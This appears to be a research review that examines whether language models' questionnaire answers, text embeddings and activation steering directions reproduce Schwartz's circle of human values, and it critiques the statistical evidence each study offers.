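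The researchers paired each of 33 models with 21 prompts, giving a population of 693 model-prompt pairs. One prompt was the usual "You are a helpful assistant". The other 20 were the value anchors from Rozen and colleagues, reworded for an AI assistant. A principal components analysis of the scores gave five factors, which the researchers named social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

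They then fitted Browne's model to the correlations between the five factors and concluded that the factors have a circumplex structure. The paper gives the factors' positions on the circle but no fit index, and it doesn't say which version of the model was used. It cites CircE, which fits the unrestricted version by default. With only five factors, that version has no degrees of freedom, so it would fit almost any correlations. A version with equal spacing or equal communality could have fitted poorly, but without a fit index we can't know how well it fitted.

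The relabelling test couldn't have settled the question either. Five variables can form only 12 different circles, so even a perfect fit gives p = 0.083, and nobody had predicted an order in advance. The correlations are also compatible with a simpler structure, a single line from caution to risk, because social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with each other and negatively with risk-taking.

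An appendix to the paper contains better evidence of a circle. Ye and colleagues scored the same population on Schwartz's ten values and correlated these scores with the five factors. If the ten values form a circle, their correlations with any other variable should rise and fall about once around it.

| Schwartz value | Correlation with risk-taking | Correlation with social responsibility |
|---|---|---|
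| Self-direction | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Hedonism | 0.49 | −0.30 |
| Achievement | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Power | 0.16 | −0.35 |
| Security | −0.78 | 0.32 |
| Conformity | −0.72 | −0.12 |
| Tradition | −0.57 | 0.19 |
| Benevolence | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Universalism | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Risk-taking follows this pattern exactly. Its correlations fall from self-direction to security and then rise on the way back, without a reversal at any step. Only about one in 1,400 random orders would do this. Social responsibility's correlations are highest for benevolence and lowest for power, as expected, but they rise and fall several times in between. These replies therefore show the opposition between openness and conservation more clearly than the one between self-transcendence and self-enhancement.

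Two things weaken this evidence. First, the risk-taking factor includes stimulation and autonomy, as well as conformity and tradition with a negative sign, so part of the pattern comes from comparing values with themselves. Second, 20 of the 21 prompts name something from a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory.

The same paper also analyzes data collected without anchors, from an earlier study in which Pablo Biedma and colleagues asked models to list the words that best represent their value system, varying only settings such as temperature. Ye and colleagues matched these words to Schwartz's values and counted how often two values appeared in the same list. Apart from the two self-enhancement values, the results mostly contradicted the circle. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the method, since two values that appear in the same list need not correlate in the usual sense. That explanation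 is fair, but the lack of anchors may also have contributed.

Ye and colleagues argue that their five factors suit models better than Schwartz's values do. In a confirmatory factor analysis, their system had a CFI of 0.68, against 0.56 for Schwartz's four higher-order values and 0.23 for his ten values. All three CFIs are far below the usual minimum of 0.90, so neither system describes the replies well. On RMSEA, where lower is better, the five factors did slightly worse than both sets of Schwartz's values (0.12, against 0.10 and 0.11).

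### People and models sort the same statements

In all these studies, a respondent can rate every value highly. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a Q-sort, in which each respondent arranges 140 moral statements in nine columns from lowest to highest priority. Each column holds a fixed number of statements, from eight at either end to 28 in the middle. The 35 human participants came from 22 countries. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families ranked the same statements from first to last, ten times at each of two temperatures, and the researchers divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes.

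The human sorts fell into three viewpoints. The largest, with 22 people, puts protection and empathy first, and the other two stress civic decency and liberty with accountability. Each statement therefore has three human coordinates, one for each viewpoint. For each model, the researchers calculated three coordinates per statement from the differences between that model's ten sorts, then rotated one set of coordinates to match the other.

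The structures did not match well. The correlation after rotation ranged from 0.04 to 0.37, and pairing the statements at random would give roughly 0.1. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances, which needs no rotation, ranged from −0.04 to 0.18. Two of the Qwen models gave the same sort every time at both temperatures, and one Gemini model did so at temperature 0, so their scores at those temperatures were undefined.

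This is weaker evidence against a human-like structure than it looks, because the human coordinates show how people with different outlooks rank a statement, while the model's show how its own ranking varies when the same prompt is repeated. A model that reproduced the main human viewpoint perfectly in all ten runs would have no score. The published figures suggest that this matters in practice. Among the models with a defined score, those with less consistent sorts tended to match people more closely, with a correlation of about −0.82 between consistency and match at either temperature.

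Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average ranking with the closest human viewpoint, which avoids this problem. The correlations were still weak, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. The task itself may be part of the reason, at least for GPT-5.1. Its average rankings under different prompt wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Rankings that change this much with the wording can't consistently match a human viewpoint closely. Perfect repetition could also indicate a problem, since a model that copies the order in which it received the statements would produce the same sort each time.

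The study provides little evidence about Schwartz's circle. Of its 140 statements, 69 belong to the region between openness and self-transcendence, only two concern power over people, and none concern stimulation, humility or power over resources. The human reference consists of three viewpoints, and the researchers did not test whether it forms a circle.

### Mistakes in naming a value

Models can also judge the values in other people's writing, and their mistakes could reveal a circle without any questionnaire. If a model confuses benevolence with universalism more often than with power, it treats the first two as more alike. The table of confusions is then a similarity matrix, and the relabelling test applies to it directly. With ten values, a random mistake would fall on one of the right answer's two neighbours 22% of the time, so a much higher share would point to a circle. Researchers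 would have to correct for values that a model names too often.

*How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations Expressed* tests whether one instance of a model can identify a value that another instance of the same model has described within a certain kind of relationship, such as one based on sharing or on authority. Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models were mostly right, but had the most trouble with self-enhancement, especially in relationships based on sharing. This set-up could test whether models confuse adjacent values more than distant ones, but the differences in accuracy don't show which values the models chose when they were wrong, so that is still unclear.

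### What the prompt supplies and what the model supplies

Value prompts create the differences between respondents. They give each value a group of respondents who put it first, so answers vary widely in every direction of the circle. Human populations are less evenly spread, since few people put power first and about half have no dominant value. The prompts' even coverage may account for some of the roundness of the models' maps.

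Longer prompts also supply part of the structure. In the descriptions that Yehudai and colleagues used, benevolence and universalism both involve the welfare of others, and tradition includes being humble and respectful. To see how much the descriptions mattered, the researchers compared them with prompts that gave only the name of the value. They asked whether the models agreed with statements about politics, ethics and personality, and correlated the answers for the four higher-order values. The two expected oppositions appeared with full descriptions but only partly with names alone.

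The model fills in how all the values left out of the prompt change in response. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the description of a value with a questionnaire that a value-prompted model had already filled in, then gave the model the behaviour questionnaires. The match with human data rose slightly for GPT-OSS-120B, from 0.66 with a value prompt to 0.68, but fell from 0.56 to 0.17 for Qwen3-235B. Some models can evidently recognise a kind of person from 40 ratings and predict how that person would behave, while others need the value described.

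Some structure appears even without a persona. With the plain prompt at temperature 0.7, runs differ only through random sampling, yet the map of Llama 3.1 70B had a misfit of 0.44, lower than two blocks would produce. When this model happens to rate one value higher than usual, its other ratings seem to shift in a partly human-like way. Familiarity with the questionnaire and general knowledge of which statements belong together could both contribute to this.

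A harder test would be to describe people who break the pattern, such as someone devoted to both power and benevolence, or to both novelty and tradition. A model that only associates values with their neighbours should add the effects of the two values. Large surveys include real people with such unusual combinations, so their ratings of the remaining values could show whether that sum is right.

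## Text embeddings and the role of training data

Prompts supply part of the structure in models' questionnaire answers, so a circle that appears without any answers would be easier to interpret. Pellert and colleagues looked for one by computing text embeddings of the 57 descriptions in the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. The resulting map of the 19 values looks fairly similar to the human one. No person or persona answered the questionnaire, so the structure must come from the wording and from what the embedding models learned about language in training.

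### How SQuID works

The method is called SQuID, for "Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials", and has five steps:

1. Embed each of the 57 items. The questionnaire has a male and a female version, so the researchers embed both and average the two vectors.
2. Average all 57 vectors and subtract the result from each item's vector.
3. Average the three items for each value, which leaves 19 vectors.
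4. Correlate each pair of value vectors across their coordinates, which gives 171 correlations.
5. Draw a flat map by multidimensional scaling, then rotate it to match a map made from human answers in 49 cultural groups.

The second step removes the shared grammar and style that keep raw embeddings from correlating negatively. Suppose each vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts, a shared part of length 3 and a part of length 1 for the item's own meaning. Two items with exactly opposite meanings then have a cosine of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8, and two unrelated items have one of 0.9. Subtracting the shared part changes these cosines to −1 and 0.

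Centring has a large effect on real embeddings. On a personality questionnaire, it widened the gap between the highest and lowest correlation from 0.14 to 1.19 for one model and from 0.23 to 0.92 for another. Any centring produces some negative correlations, so the important question is which values they involve.

Pellert and colleagues describe two earlier ways around the problem. One team retrained a model on pairs of sentences, giving contradictory pairs a negative similarity. Another ignored the sign and predicted only how strongly two items were related. SQuID needs no retraining and works with any embedding model.

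### Five models against human data

The researchers tested a leading open model, a leading closed one, two smaller general models, and one that another team had trained on personality questionnaires. The table shows the results. Alpha (Cronbach's alpha) measures how closely related the three items for each value are, averaged over the 19 values. The two congruence columns compare the horizontal and vertical positions on the model's map with those on the human map, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column roughly converts the congruence scores into the misfit measure used for questionnaire answers in the previous section, where lower is better.

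| Embedding model | Alpha | Congruence, first axis | Congruence, second axis | Approximate misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Gemini embedding | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Jina v3 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| KaLM mini | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Human answers | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| Random vectors | −0.05 | – | – | – |

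Only Linq and Gemini clearly do better than a map that just splits the values into two blocks (about 0.6), and neither does as well as a map with four groups and no finer order (about 0.2). The map from mpnet-personality may be no better than chance (about 0.92). That is surprising for a model trained on human correlations between questionnaire items, but the training ignored the sign of those correlations, which probably taught the model to treat opposites as similar.

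Pellert and colleagues report most of their other results for Linq, the best model. The 171 correlations between its value vectors correlate at 0.74 with the human ones, which explains 55% of their variance. To put this in context, we can calculate how well some simple patterns would correlate with an ideal, evenly spaced circle:

- Eight of the 171 pairs are parts of the same older value, such as the two kinds of power. If only these pairs were similar, the correlation would be about 0.32.
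- Two blocks of personal and social values would give about 0.55.
- The four higher-order values in the right places, with no finer order, would give about 0.80.

Linq's embeddings therefore do more than place near-synonyms together or split the values into two blocks. But neither the correlation nor the map shows that the embeddings order the values within the four groups.

The map also looks rounder than the underlying data. When the researchers replaced scaling with principal components analysis, the same clusters appeared but the circle was less clear. They say this is because principal components need not preserve distances. Another possible reason is that scaling tends to spread points into a ring when two dimensions are too few.

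### Similar wording or similar meaning?

Linq's average alpha is higher than the human one, but this may reflect the wording of the items more than the values they measure. Its highest alphas are 0.92 for care for nature and 0.91 for societal security. The three nature items all mention nature or the natural environment, so any method that compares texts should find them similar. The humility items share fewer words, and their alpha is only 0.46 (0.47 in the human data).

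Neighbouring values raise the same problem. Questionnaire items about benevolence and universalism will naturally share words for care and help, and the embeddings may pick up those words. Pellert and colleagues compare alpha with a baseline of random numbers, but a simple count of the words that two items share would be a more demanding baseline. If it reproduced the human correlations nearly as well as Linq does, the embeddings would add little.

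However, items for neighbouring values use related words partly because the values themselves are related, and people who judge the meanings of values arrange them roughly as Schwartz does. Wording may also contribute to the circle found in people's answers, since a consistent person will give similar ratings to two items that mean nearly the same thing. The embeddings suggest that much of the circle's broad layout is already present in the questionnaire's wording, but they can't show that people who prize power give less weight to benevolence.

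### How co-occurrence can produce a circle

A model could learn this layout from ordinary writing if related value words tend to appear near each other. The best-understood example of such learning is the months of the year, which form a circle in many language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this circle mathematically from how often words occur together.

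They start with older embeddings such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words occur near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and PᵢPⱼ is the probability expected if the words were unrelated. The quantity is positive when the words appear together more often than chance predicts. Training assigns each word a vector so that the products of these vectors match the table of these quantities as closely as possible.

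Now suppose the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. Each row of the table is then the same as the row above, shifted by one month. The main directions of variation in such a table are always sine and cosine waves. A month at angle θ gets the coordinates

a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …

The first two coordinates describe a circle, and the later ones add higher-frequency waves. These waves are the harmonics of Browne's circular process model, and the squares of the a terms play the same role as its b weights. So if value words co-occurred in this way, Browne's model would fit their vectors even without any respondents or any conflict between goals.

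The circle is clearer when co-occurrence falls more gradually with distance. If co-occurrence falls exponentially, as it roughly does for months, then aₙ² is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ is the distance over which it falls substantially, on a scale where half the circle has length 1. With σ = 1, the circle has about 3.7 times the variance of the first ripple. With σ = 0.1, the ratio is only 1.3, and a map of the first two dimensions would leave out most of the structure.

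The predictions matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia, as well as larger text embedding models and language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the mathematics to other symmetries, including one that explains why models place celestial objects on a sphere. Values are harder to analyze than months because they are probably unevenly spaced. Karkada and colleagues could not solve the uneven case exactly, but for the American states, which are irregularly spaced, the main directions still varied smoothly across the country.

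A ring of points is also a weaker finding than the continuum Schwartz describes. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined a language model's activations for the days of the week in excerpts from web text. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, but they did not systematically fill the gaps between days. If values form a continuum, a sentence that expresses something between achievement and power should fall between the two, but a map of 19 averages can't test this.

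### Value words in ordinary writing

The explanation works for values only if value words co-occur in a circular pattern. Bardi, Calogero and Mullen (2008), in *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*, chose three words for each of Schwartz's ten values and used Google to count the web pages where pairs of them appeared together. They measured how closely two words were linked by dividing the number of pages containing both by the average number containing each. The result was 0.09 for kindness and mercy, both benevolence words, but 0.03 for kindness and strength, a power word. This check compared words for the same value with words for different values, so it supports ten clusters but doesn't test their order around the circle.

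Bardi and colleagues also searched American newspapers from 1900 to 2000. For each year, they calculated the share of pages that contained all three words for a value, such as luxury, pleasure and delight for hedonism. They then correlated the values across the 101 years and compared these correlations with those from 545 American students. They report that the two patterns converged. Most of these newspapers appeared before Schwartz published his theory, so descriptions of the theory can't explain the result.

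There are two reasons for caution, though. The comparison used 55 correlations, but ten values form only 45 pairs, so it seems to have included each value's correlation with itself, which would improve the match. The newspaper correlations also show which values became more or less common in the same years, perhaps because of wars or economic crises, whereas word vectors are based on which words occur close together.

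*Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, by Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, is the largest study of this kind. Their dictionary has 1,068 words, each assigned to one value, and they applied it to fiction, blogs, essays and Facebook updates by more than 180,000 people. For each text they calculated how often each value came up relative to the others, and they mapped the correlations between values. Schwartz's two oppositions appeared in every collection they mapped.

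The finer positions were less stable. Self-enhancement was closer to conservation than to openness in three of five collections. Power and achievement moved towards the centre of the map in Facebook updates and personal blogs, while universalism and hedonism did so in fiction. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* reports that universalism tended to merge with the conservation values and that hedonism was often close to benevolence.

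The theory also influenced the dictionary, because some of the words came from Schwartz's questionnaires and experts assigned all the words to his ten values. That could help create the categories, but it doesn't determine which of them appear in the same texts. Studies that started without his categories have produced quite different maps. Ponizovskiy and colleagues review several, including one of English and German value words that resembled no existing theory. They argue that such maps mix the structure of values with features of the particular texts, and that the general layout still agrees with the four higher-order values.

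*ValuesML* offers a closer look, because it records which values occur in the same sentence. Experts labelled 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. The dataset's makers then calculated how much more or less often two values shared a sentence than their overall frequencies would predict. Averaging these ratios by distance on the circle of ten values gives the following:

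| Steps apart on the circle | Average co-occurrence ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.51 |
| 5 (opposites) | 0.85, or 0.46 without hedonism and tradition |

Hedonism and tradition have the highest ratio of any pair, 2.41, although they are opposites here. *ValuesML* attributes this to passages about festivals and national celebrations. Without that pair, the averages fall steadily, as the circle predicts. But the individual pairs are much less orderly than the averages. Only 461 of the 800 order predictions hold and 332 fail, which gives a correspondence index of 0.16. Values that formed two blocks would give an index of 0.38.

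The labelling rules probably make the order look worse than it is. Annotators were supposed to choose one dominant value where they could, and the candidates would often be neighbours. This may be why conformity and tradition have a ratio of only 0.33. But the annotators had also studied Schwartz's theory, which could have made their labels agree with it more than the text does.

*Value Faces* found a more regular pattern in conversations. Conversations that scored higher on stimulation tended to score higher on hedonism and self-direction and lower on conformity. But an automated system scored them, so some of the pattern could come from the scorer.

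These studies make it plausible that the two oppositions come from ordinary writing, but it is less certain that the order within each group does. Linq's embeddings show about the same amount of structure.

The most direct test would be to look for the circle in older word vectors, but most research on them has had other aims. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) looks up the nearest neighbours of value words in vectors made by latent semantic analysis, a method based on word counts. Nearest neighbours can show that two values are close, but a circle also depends on which values are far apart.

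### Descriptions of the theory

Thousands of academic papers discuss Schwartz's values, and many explain which values are compatible and which conflict. A model could learn the circle from these explanations. It could also learn it from the order in which papers list the values. Bardi and colleagues list them from power to security, and Ponizovskiy and colleagues list them in reverse. In either order, neighbours on the circle are usually next to each other in the list.

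Power and security are neighbours on the circle but stand at opposite ends of such lists. Karkada and colleagues predict mathematically that a cycle such as the months forms a closed loop, while a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, forms an open curve. Embeddings that had learned from lists should therefore have a wide gap between power and security. Human data often have a gap there too, so finding one in a model would not show that the model had learned from lists.

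Descriptions of the theory could affect SQuID only if a model also connected the questionnaire items with the names of the values, which most items don't contain. Linq received the questionnaire's instructions as a prompt, which could have helped it recognise the source. But the Gemini model received no prompt and still produced the second-best map, so a model doesn't need this hint to produce a fair match.

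### Memorised questionnaires

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how familiar 21 chatbot models were with four psychological questionnaires. One was the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, an older version of the one used for SQuID. The table gives three of the results for this questionnaire.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
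|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the real wording) | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.41 for a definition of the value |
| Fill in the missing key word of an item | 0.57 | 0.88 | No clear baseline |
| Match an item to one of the ten values (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.10 for guessing |

Han and colleagues conclude that this questionnaire shows strong contamination, meaning that it was in the models' training data. The first task gives the weakest support for this, because the models' answers were on average no closer to the real item than a plain definition of the value would be. That result could understate how much the models memorized, since a model could have memorized every item but not which one is number 23.

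The other two tasks have the opposite problem, because a model could do well on them without having seen the questionnaire. Anyone who understands English could match an item about having a good time to hedonism, and could often guess a missing key word from the rest of the sentence. GPT-5's score of 0.88 on key words suggests memory, but a fair test would compare it with the model's score on new items written in the same style. The study also tested chatbots, not the embedding models that Pellert and colleagues used.

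Even perfect memory of the items would not be enough to produce a circle. The questionnaire mixes the values together and doesn't label them, so nothing in its text links an achievement item more closely to power than to benevolence. The scoring key lists which items belong to the same value, which could produce separate clusters, but their order would have to come from descriptions of the theory or the meanings of the words. Memorisation of the items is therefore the weakest of the three explanations for the circle, although it could still raise alpha.

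### Experiments that could separate the sources

None of these studies changed the training text to test whether the circle of values would disappear. The table lists the results we should expect from several such experiments if only one source were responsible for the circle.

| Experiment | Ordinary writing | Descriptions of the theory | Questionnaires and scoring keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only on text older than the theory | Circle remains | No circle | No clusters |
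| Remove descriptions of the theory from the training text | Circle remains | No circle | Clusters remain |
| Embed new items with new wording | Circle remains | Circle remains | Clusters weaken |
| Replace value words with invented names in ordinary text only | Invented names form a circle | They do not | They do not |

The first experiment is probably the easiest. Researchers can train word vectors on an ordinary computer, using the large archives of books and newspapers from before the late 1980s, when Schwartz began to publish the theory. Any circle in those vectors would have to come from ordinary writing. If none appeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because simple word vectors may miss structure that larger models learn.

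Removing a pattern from training data can be difficult because other text may preserve it. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The order survived because other words co-occur with particular months, as "ski" does with December and "beach" with August. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to preserve the circle, but number words did not help. Similarly, deleting every sentence that mentions both power and achievement would not rule out co-occurrence as the source of their arrangement, because words such as "promotion" and "salary" could still connect them. Removing descriptions of Schwartz's theory would be more informative, but the filter would also have to catch paraphrases that don't mention him.

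Using made-up words would avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers could substitute them for "loyalty", "wealth" and other value words throughout ordinary text, while leaving descriptions of the theory unchanged. The made-up words would appear in the same contexts as the originals but have no connection with Schwartz. The reverse experiment would put the made-up words only in the descriptions. A third experiment would train a model on articles about a false theory that puts the values in a scrambled order, then check whether the embeddings of ordinary items move towards that order. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) similarly uses a scrambled circle as a control, to test whether the true order helps a program recognise values in text.

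New items are the only option for closed models, whose training text outsiders can't change. *Value Portrait* (2025) is a possible source. It drew its items from questions that people asked chatbots and linked them to values using human participants' answers. Nobody wrote these items to fit Schwartz's definitions, so items for neighbouring values are less likely to share vocabulary.

Researchers could also separate wording from meaning by writing items for opposed values in almost the same words, such as "It is important to her to obey her boss" and "It is important to her to defy her boss". Items for neighbouring values would share as few words as possible. A method that mainly compares words would then place opposed values close together and neighbouring values far apart.

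## Value directions in a model's activations

Activations come from the language model itself while it reads or writes, so they are closer to whatever produces its answers than text embeddings are. Those embeddings often come from a separate model trained only to represent finished sentences. Two studies have compared directions in activations with Schwartz's circle: *Steering Geometry*, by Abootorabi and colleagues, and *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. Both report a human-like layout, but the directions fit the circle less closely than the studies' maps suggest.

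### Turning answers into a direction

A difference of means, the simplest way to find a value direction, subtracts the average activations for neutral answers from the average for answers that express the value. With n questions q, the direction is

v = (1/n) Σ [a(qᵢ, value answer) − a(qᵢ, neutral answer)]

where a is the list of activations. Suppose a layer had only three numbers. For a question about a national park, an answer that stresses protecting nature gives (6, 3, 1) and a neutral answer gives (6, 1, 1), so the difference is (0, 2, 0). For a question about fuel taxes, the two answers give (2, 4, 3) and (2, 1, 2), a difference of (0, 3, 1). The average is (0, 2.5, 0.5). The first number, which depended on the topic, has dropped out because both answers to a question share it. Real layers have thousands of numbers, for example 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B.

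A direction can still capture topics that often appear alongside the value. If answers about achievement tend to be about jobs, the achievement direction may partly represent work. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) proposes a way to control for such context when identifying directions for ten basic values.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart and use its weights as the direction, as *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* did. The classifiers were accurate (F1 of about 0.95), but adding their weights to Qwen2.5-7B's activations raised its questionnaire scores for the target value by only 1.72 points on average, compared with 2.41 for differences of means. A classifier only has to separate the two sets of answers, and the direction that best separates them can differ from the direction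 between their averages.

The gain also depends on which tokens (words or pieces of words) are used. Averaging over every token gave a gain of 2.43 points, while using only the middle five gave 0.13. The study therefore averages over whole responses. Abootorabi and colleagues use the last token for several of their methods, so the two studies do not measure quite the same thing.

### Twenty values and seven methods

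For *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi and colleagues built 26,428 examples. All but 911 came from an existing collection of arguments that people had labelled with values. They turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used the supporting premise as the answer that expresses the value. A language model wrote the neutral answers. In a manual check of 100 examples, 89% of the generated answers were valid. Most of the others still expressed the value or differed too little from the human answer.

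People therefore wrote most of the answers that express values, and a machine wrote the neutral ones. Any difference in style between the two will appear in all 20 directions, but centring removes it if it is about the same for every value. Using neutral answers also avoids pairing each value with its opposite, so if the directions for power and universalism turn out to be opposed, the examples did not force that result.

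The researchers sampled 200 examples per value and chose the layer by a rule that doesn't depend on the circle. They then computed the rank correlation between the 190 centred cosines and the similarities on an ideal circle, where two values k steps apart have a similarity of cos(18° × k).

The researchers compared seven ways of finding directions. Some methods bend or rotate activations and have no single direction, so they defined the direction as the average change that a method makes to the activations. The table gives the rank correlations with the ideal circle. The first row is a baseline that averages the activations for answers expressing the value and subtracts nothing.

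| Method | How it works | Qwen3.5-9B base | Qwen3.5-9B instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Averages the answers that express the value | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| CAA (contrastive activation addition) | Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| SAS (sparse activation steering) | Difference of means between sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| SphericalSteer | Rotates activations towards the CAA direction | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
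| ODESteer | Moves activations in small steps towards the side that a classifier links with the value | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| OPT | Adjusts a vector until the model favours the value's answer | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| BiPO | Similar, with an objective taken from preference training | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| COLD-Steer | Estimates how one small training step would shift the activations | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

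SAS gets its sparse features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts each set of activations into a longer list with only a few active entries. Ideally, each entry represents one recognisable thing. SAS drops the features that both kinds of answer share, which may be why it does best on Qwen. It does worse than CAA on Llama, so neither method is generally better. SphericalSteer starts from the CAA direction, so its similar scores are not independent evidence.

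Subtracting the neutral answers seems to double the correlation on Qwen, from 0.22 to 0.46, but part of this improvement may come from centring alone if the researchers did not centre the raw activations. They also report a separation score, the average cosine for closely related values minus the average for values in opposing groups. It is 0.39 for CAA and only 0.0009 for raw activations. Without centring, a gap that small would be expected, because the raw averages would all point in nearly the same direction.

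OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer find a vector by its effect on the output. Their vectors show almost no circular structure, and Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the methods learn shortcuts. These methods can settle on any vector that changes the model's choice of answer, and a space with thousands of dimensions contains many such vectors. Twenty separate searches can easily produce 20 nearly perpendicular vectors, even if the model represents values in a perfect circle. The low scores are therefore better evidence about the search methods than about the model.

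The case for shortcuts also depends on the optimised vectors working about as well as the others. On Qwen they roughly do. OPT raised the share of answers expressing the target value by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 for SAS and 11.7 for CAA. On Llama the optimised vectors were less effective, and the three methods that produce them gained only 6.0 to 7.5 points, compared with 17.6 for CAA and 19.9 for SAS.

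The researchers repeated the comparison using moral foundations theory, which groups six kinds of moral concern into two families. CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer again separated the families much better than the optimised vectors. But the theory doesn't predict a circle, so this result is evidence only that the methods differ.

### How good is a correlation of 0.51?

The best score, 0.51 for SAS, leaves about three quarters of the variance in rank order unexplained (1 − 0.51² = 0.74). Some of the shortfall may come from the target, since values are spaced exactly evenly on the ideal circle but not in human data. For comparison, we can calculate how some simpler patterns would score on the same measure, assuming small random differences break any ties.

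| Pattern among 20 values | Rank correlation with the ideal circle |
|---|---|
| Only subtypes of the same older value are similar, such as the two kinds of power | 0.14 |
| Two half-circles of ten values, with no order inside them | 0.48 |
| Four groups of five in the right places, with no order inside them | 0.73 |
| Perfect circle | 1 |

SAS does far better than a pattern of near-synonyms, but only slightly better than a pattern of two unordered halves. The published p-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, overstate the evidence because they are calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent. Still, shuffling the names would rarely give a correlation near 0.5.

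The paper's second measure helps distinguish a noisy circle from distinct groups. It ignores the angles and scores each pair of values only by their relation in Schwartz's grouping: same family, same higher-order group, unrelated, or opposed. By a rough calculation, two blocks or four groups would score higher on this measure than against the ideal circle, while a noisy circle would score about a fifth lower. On Qwen, SAS scored 0.39 on this measure and 0.51 against the circle, and CAA scored 0.34 and 0.46. On Llama, CAA scored 0.42 and 0.50. These results look more like a noisy circle than distinct groups, but the evidence is indirect and depends on how the researchers classified values on a boundary, such as hedonism and face.

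### Larger models

Abootorabi and colleagues also computed CAA directions for 14 base models. Sizes in the table are in billions of weights.

| Model family | Rank correlation with the ideal circle, by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.25 (0.8), 0.34 (2), 0.41 (4), 0.46 (9) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7), 0.31 (14), 0.33 (32) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.13 (1), 0.30 (4), 0.41 (12) |
| Gemma 4 | 0.38 (31) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.37 (8), but 0.50 elsewhere in the paper |
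| Mistral | 0.32 (7) |
| Falcon | 0.20 (7) |

In every family with several sizes, the larger models fit the circle better. SphericalSteer shows the same trend in both Qwen families, but scores from raw activations don't rise steadily with size. Using a new sample of examples changed CAA's score by 0.02 to 0.03, so the difference between the two largest Qwen2.5 models could be chance. The rise from 0.25 to 0.46 in Qwen3.5 is too large to be explained that way.

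Larger models may well represent values in a more orderly way, as the researchers conclude, but they may also just be easier to measure. If a larger model separates the two kinds of answer more cleanly, the same 200 examples will give a less noisy direction, which raises the correlation even if the underlying layout is the same. To check this, one could compute each direction twice, from separate halves of the examples, and see whether the two versions agree better in larger models.

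Factors other than size clearly matter, since Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights scores higher than Gemma 4 with 31 billion, although Gemma 4 is a much stronger model. The researchers note that Qwen's advantage is consistent with better training data. They also see a trend towards better geometry in newer families, but this depends on which of the two figures for Llama 3.1 is used. The lower figure, 0.37, fits the trend because it falls between the scores for Mistral and the newer Qwen3.5. If the figure is 0.50, Llama 3.1 beats Qwen3.5-9B and the trend largely disappears.

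The paper describes both Llama figures as results for CAA on the base model and doesn't explain the difference. The choice of examples probably isn't the cause, because Llama's score stayed between 0.43 and 0.53 when the researchers drew new examples, paraphrased them, or favoured those with a single label. A different layer or a different version of the model could explain the difference. Qwen3.5-9B has the same score in both places, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the whole comparison.

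### Before and after instruction tuning

Every method fits the circle less well on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B than on the base version. The score for SAS falls from 0.51 to 0.33, and the score for CAA falls from 0.46 to 0.24. Abootorabi and colleagues call this value geometry drift and attribute it to the later training.

Instruction tuning may preserve the broad oppositions between values better than their finer order. For SAS, the separation between related and opposed values hardly changes (0.395 before tuning, 0.393 after), even though the correlation with the circle drops by a third. But for CAA, the separation also falls, from 0.39 to 0.26. The fall may be unrelated to values, since instruction tuning changes how a model handles questions, which could add noise to directions that come from questions and answers. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is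 too early to say that instruction tuning generally weakens the circle.

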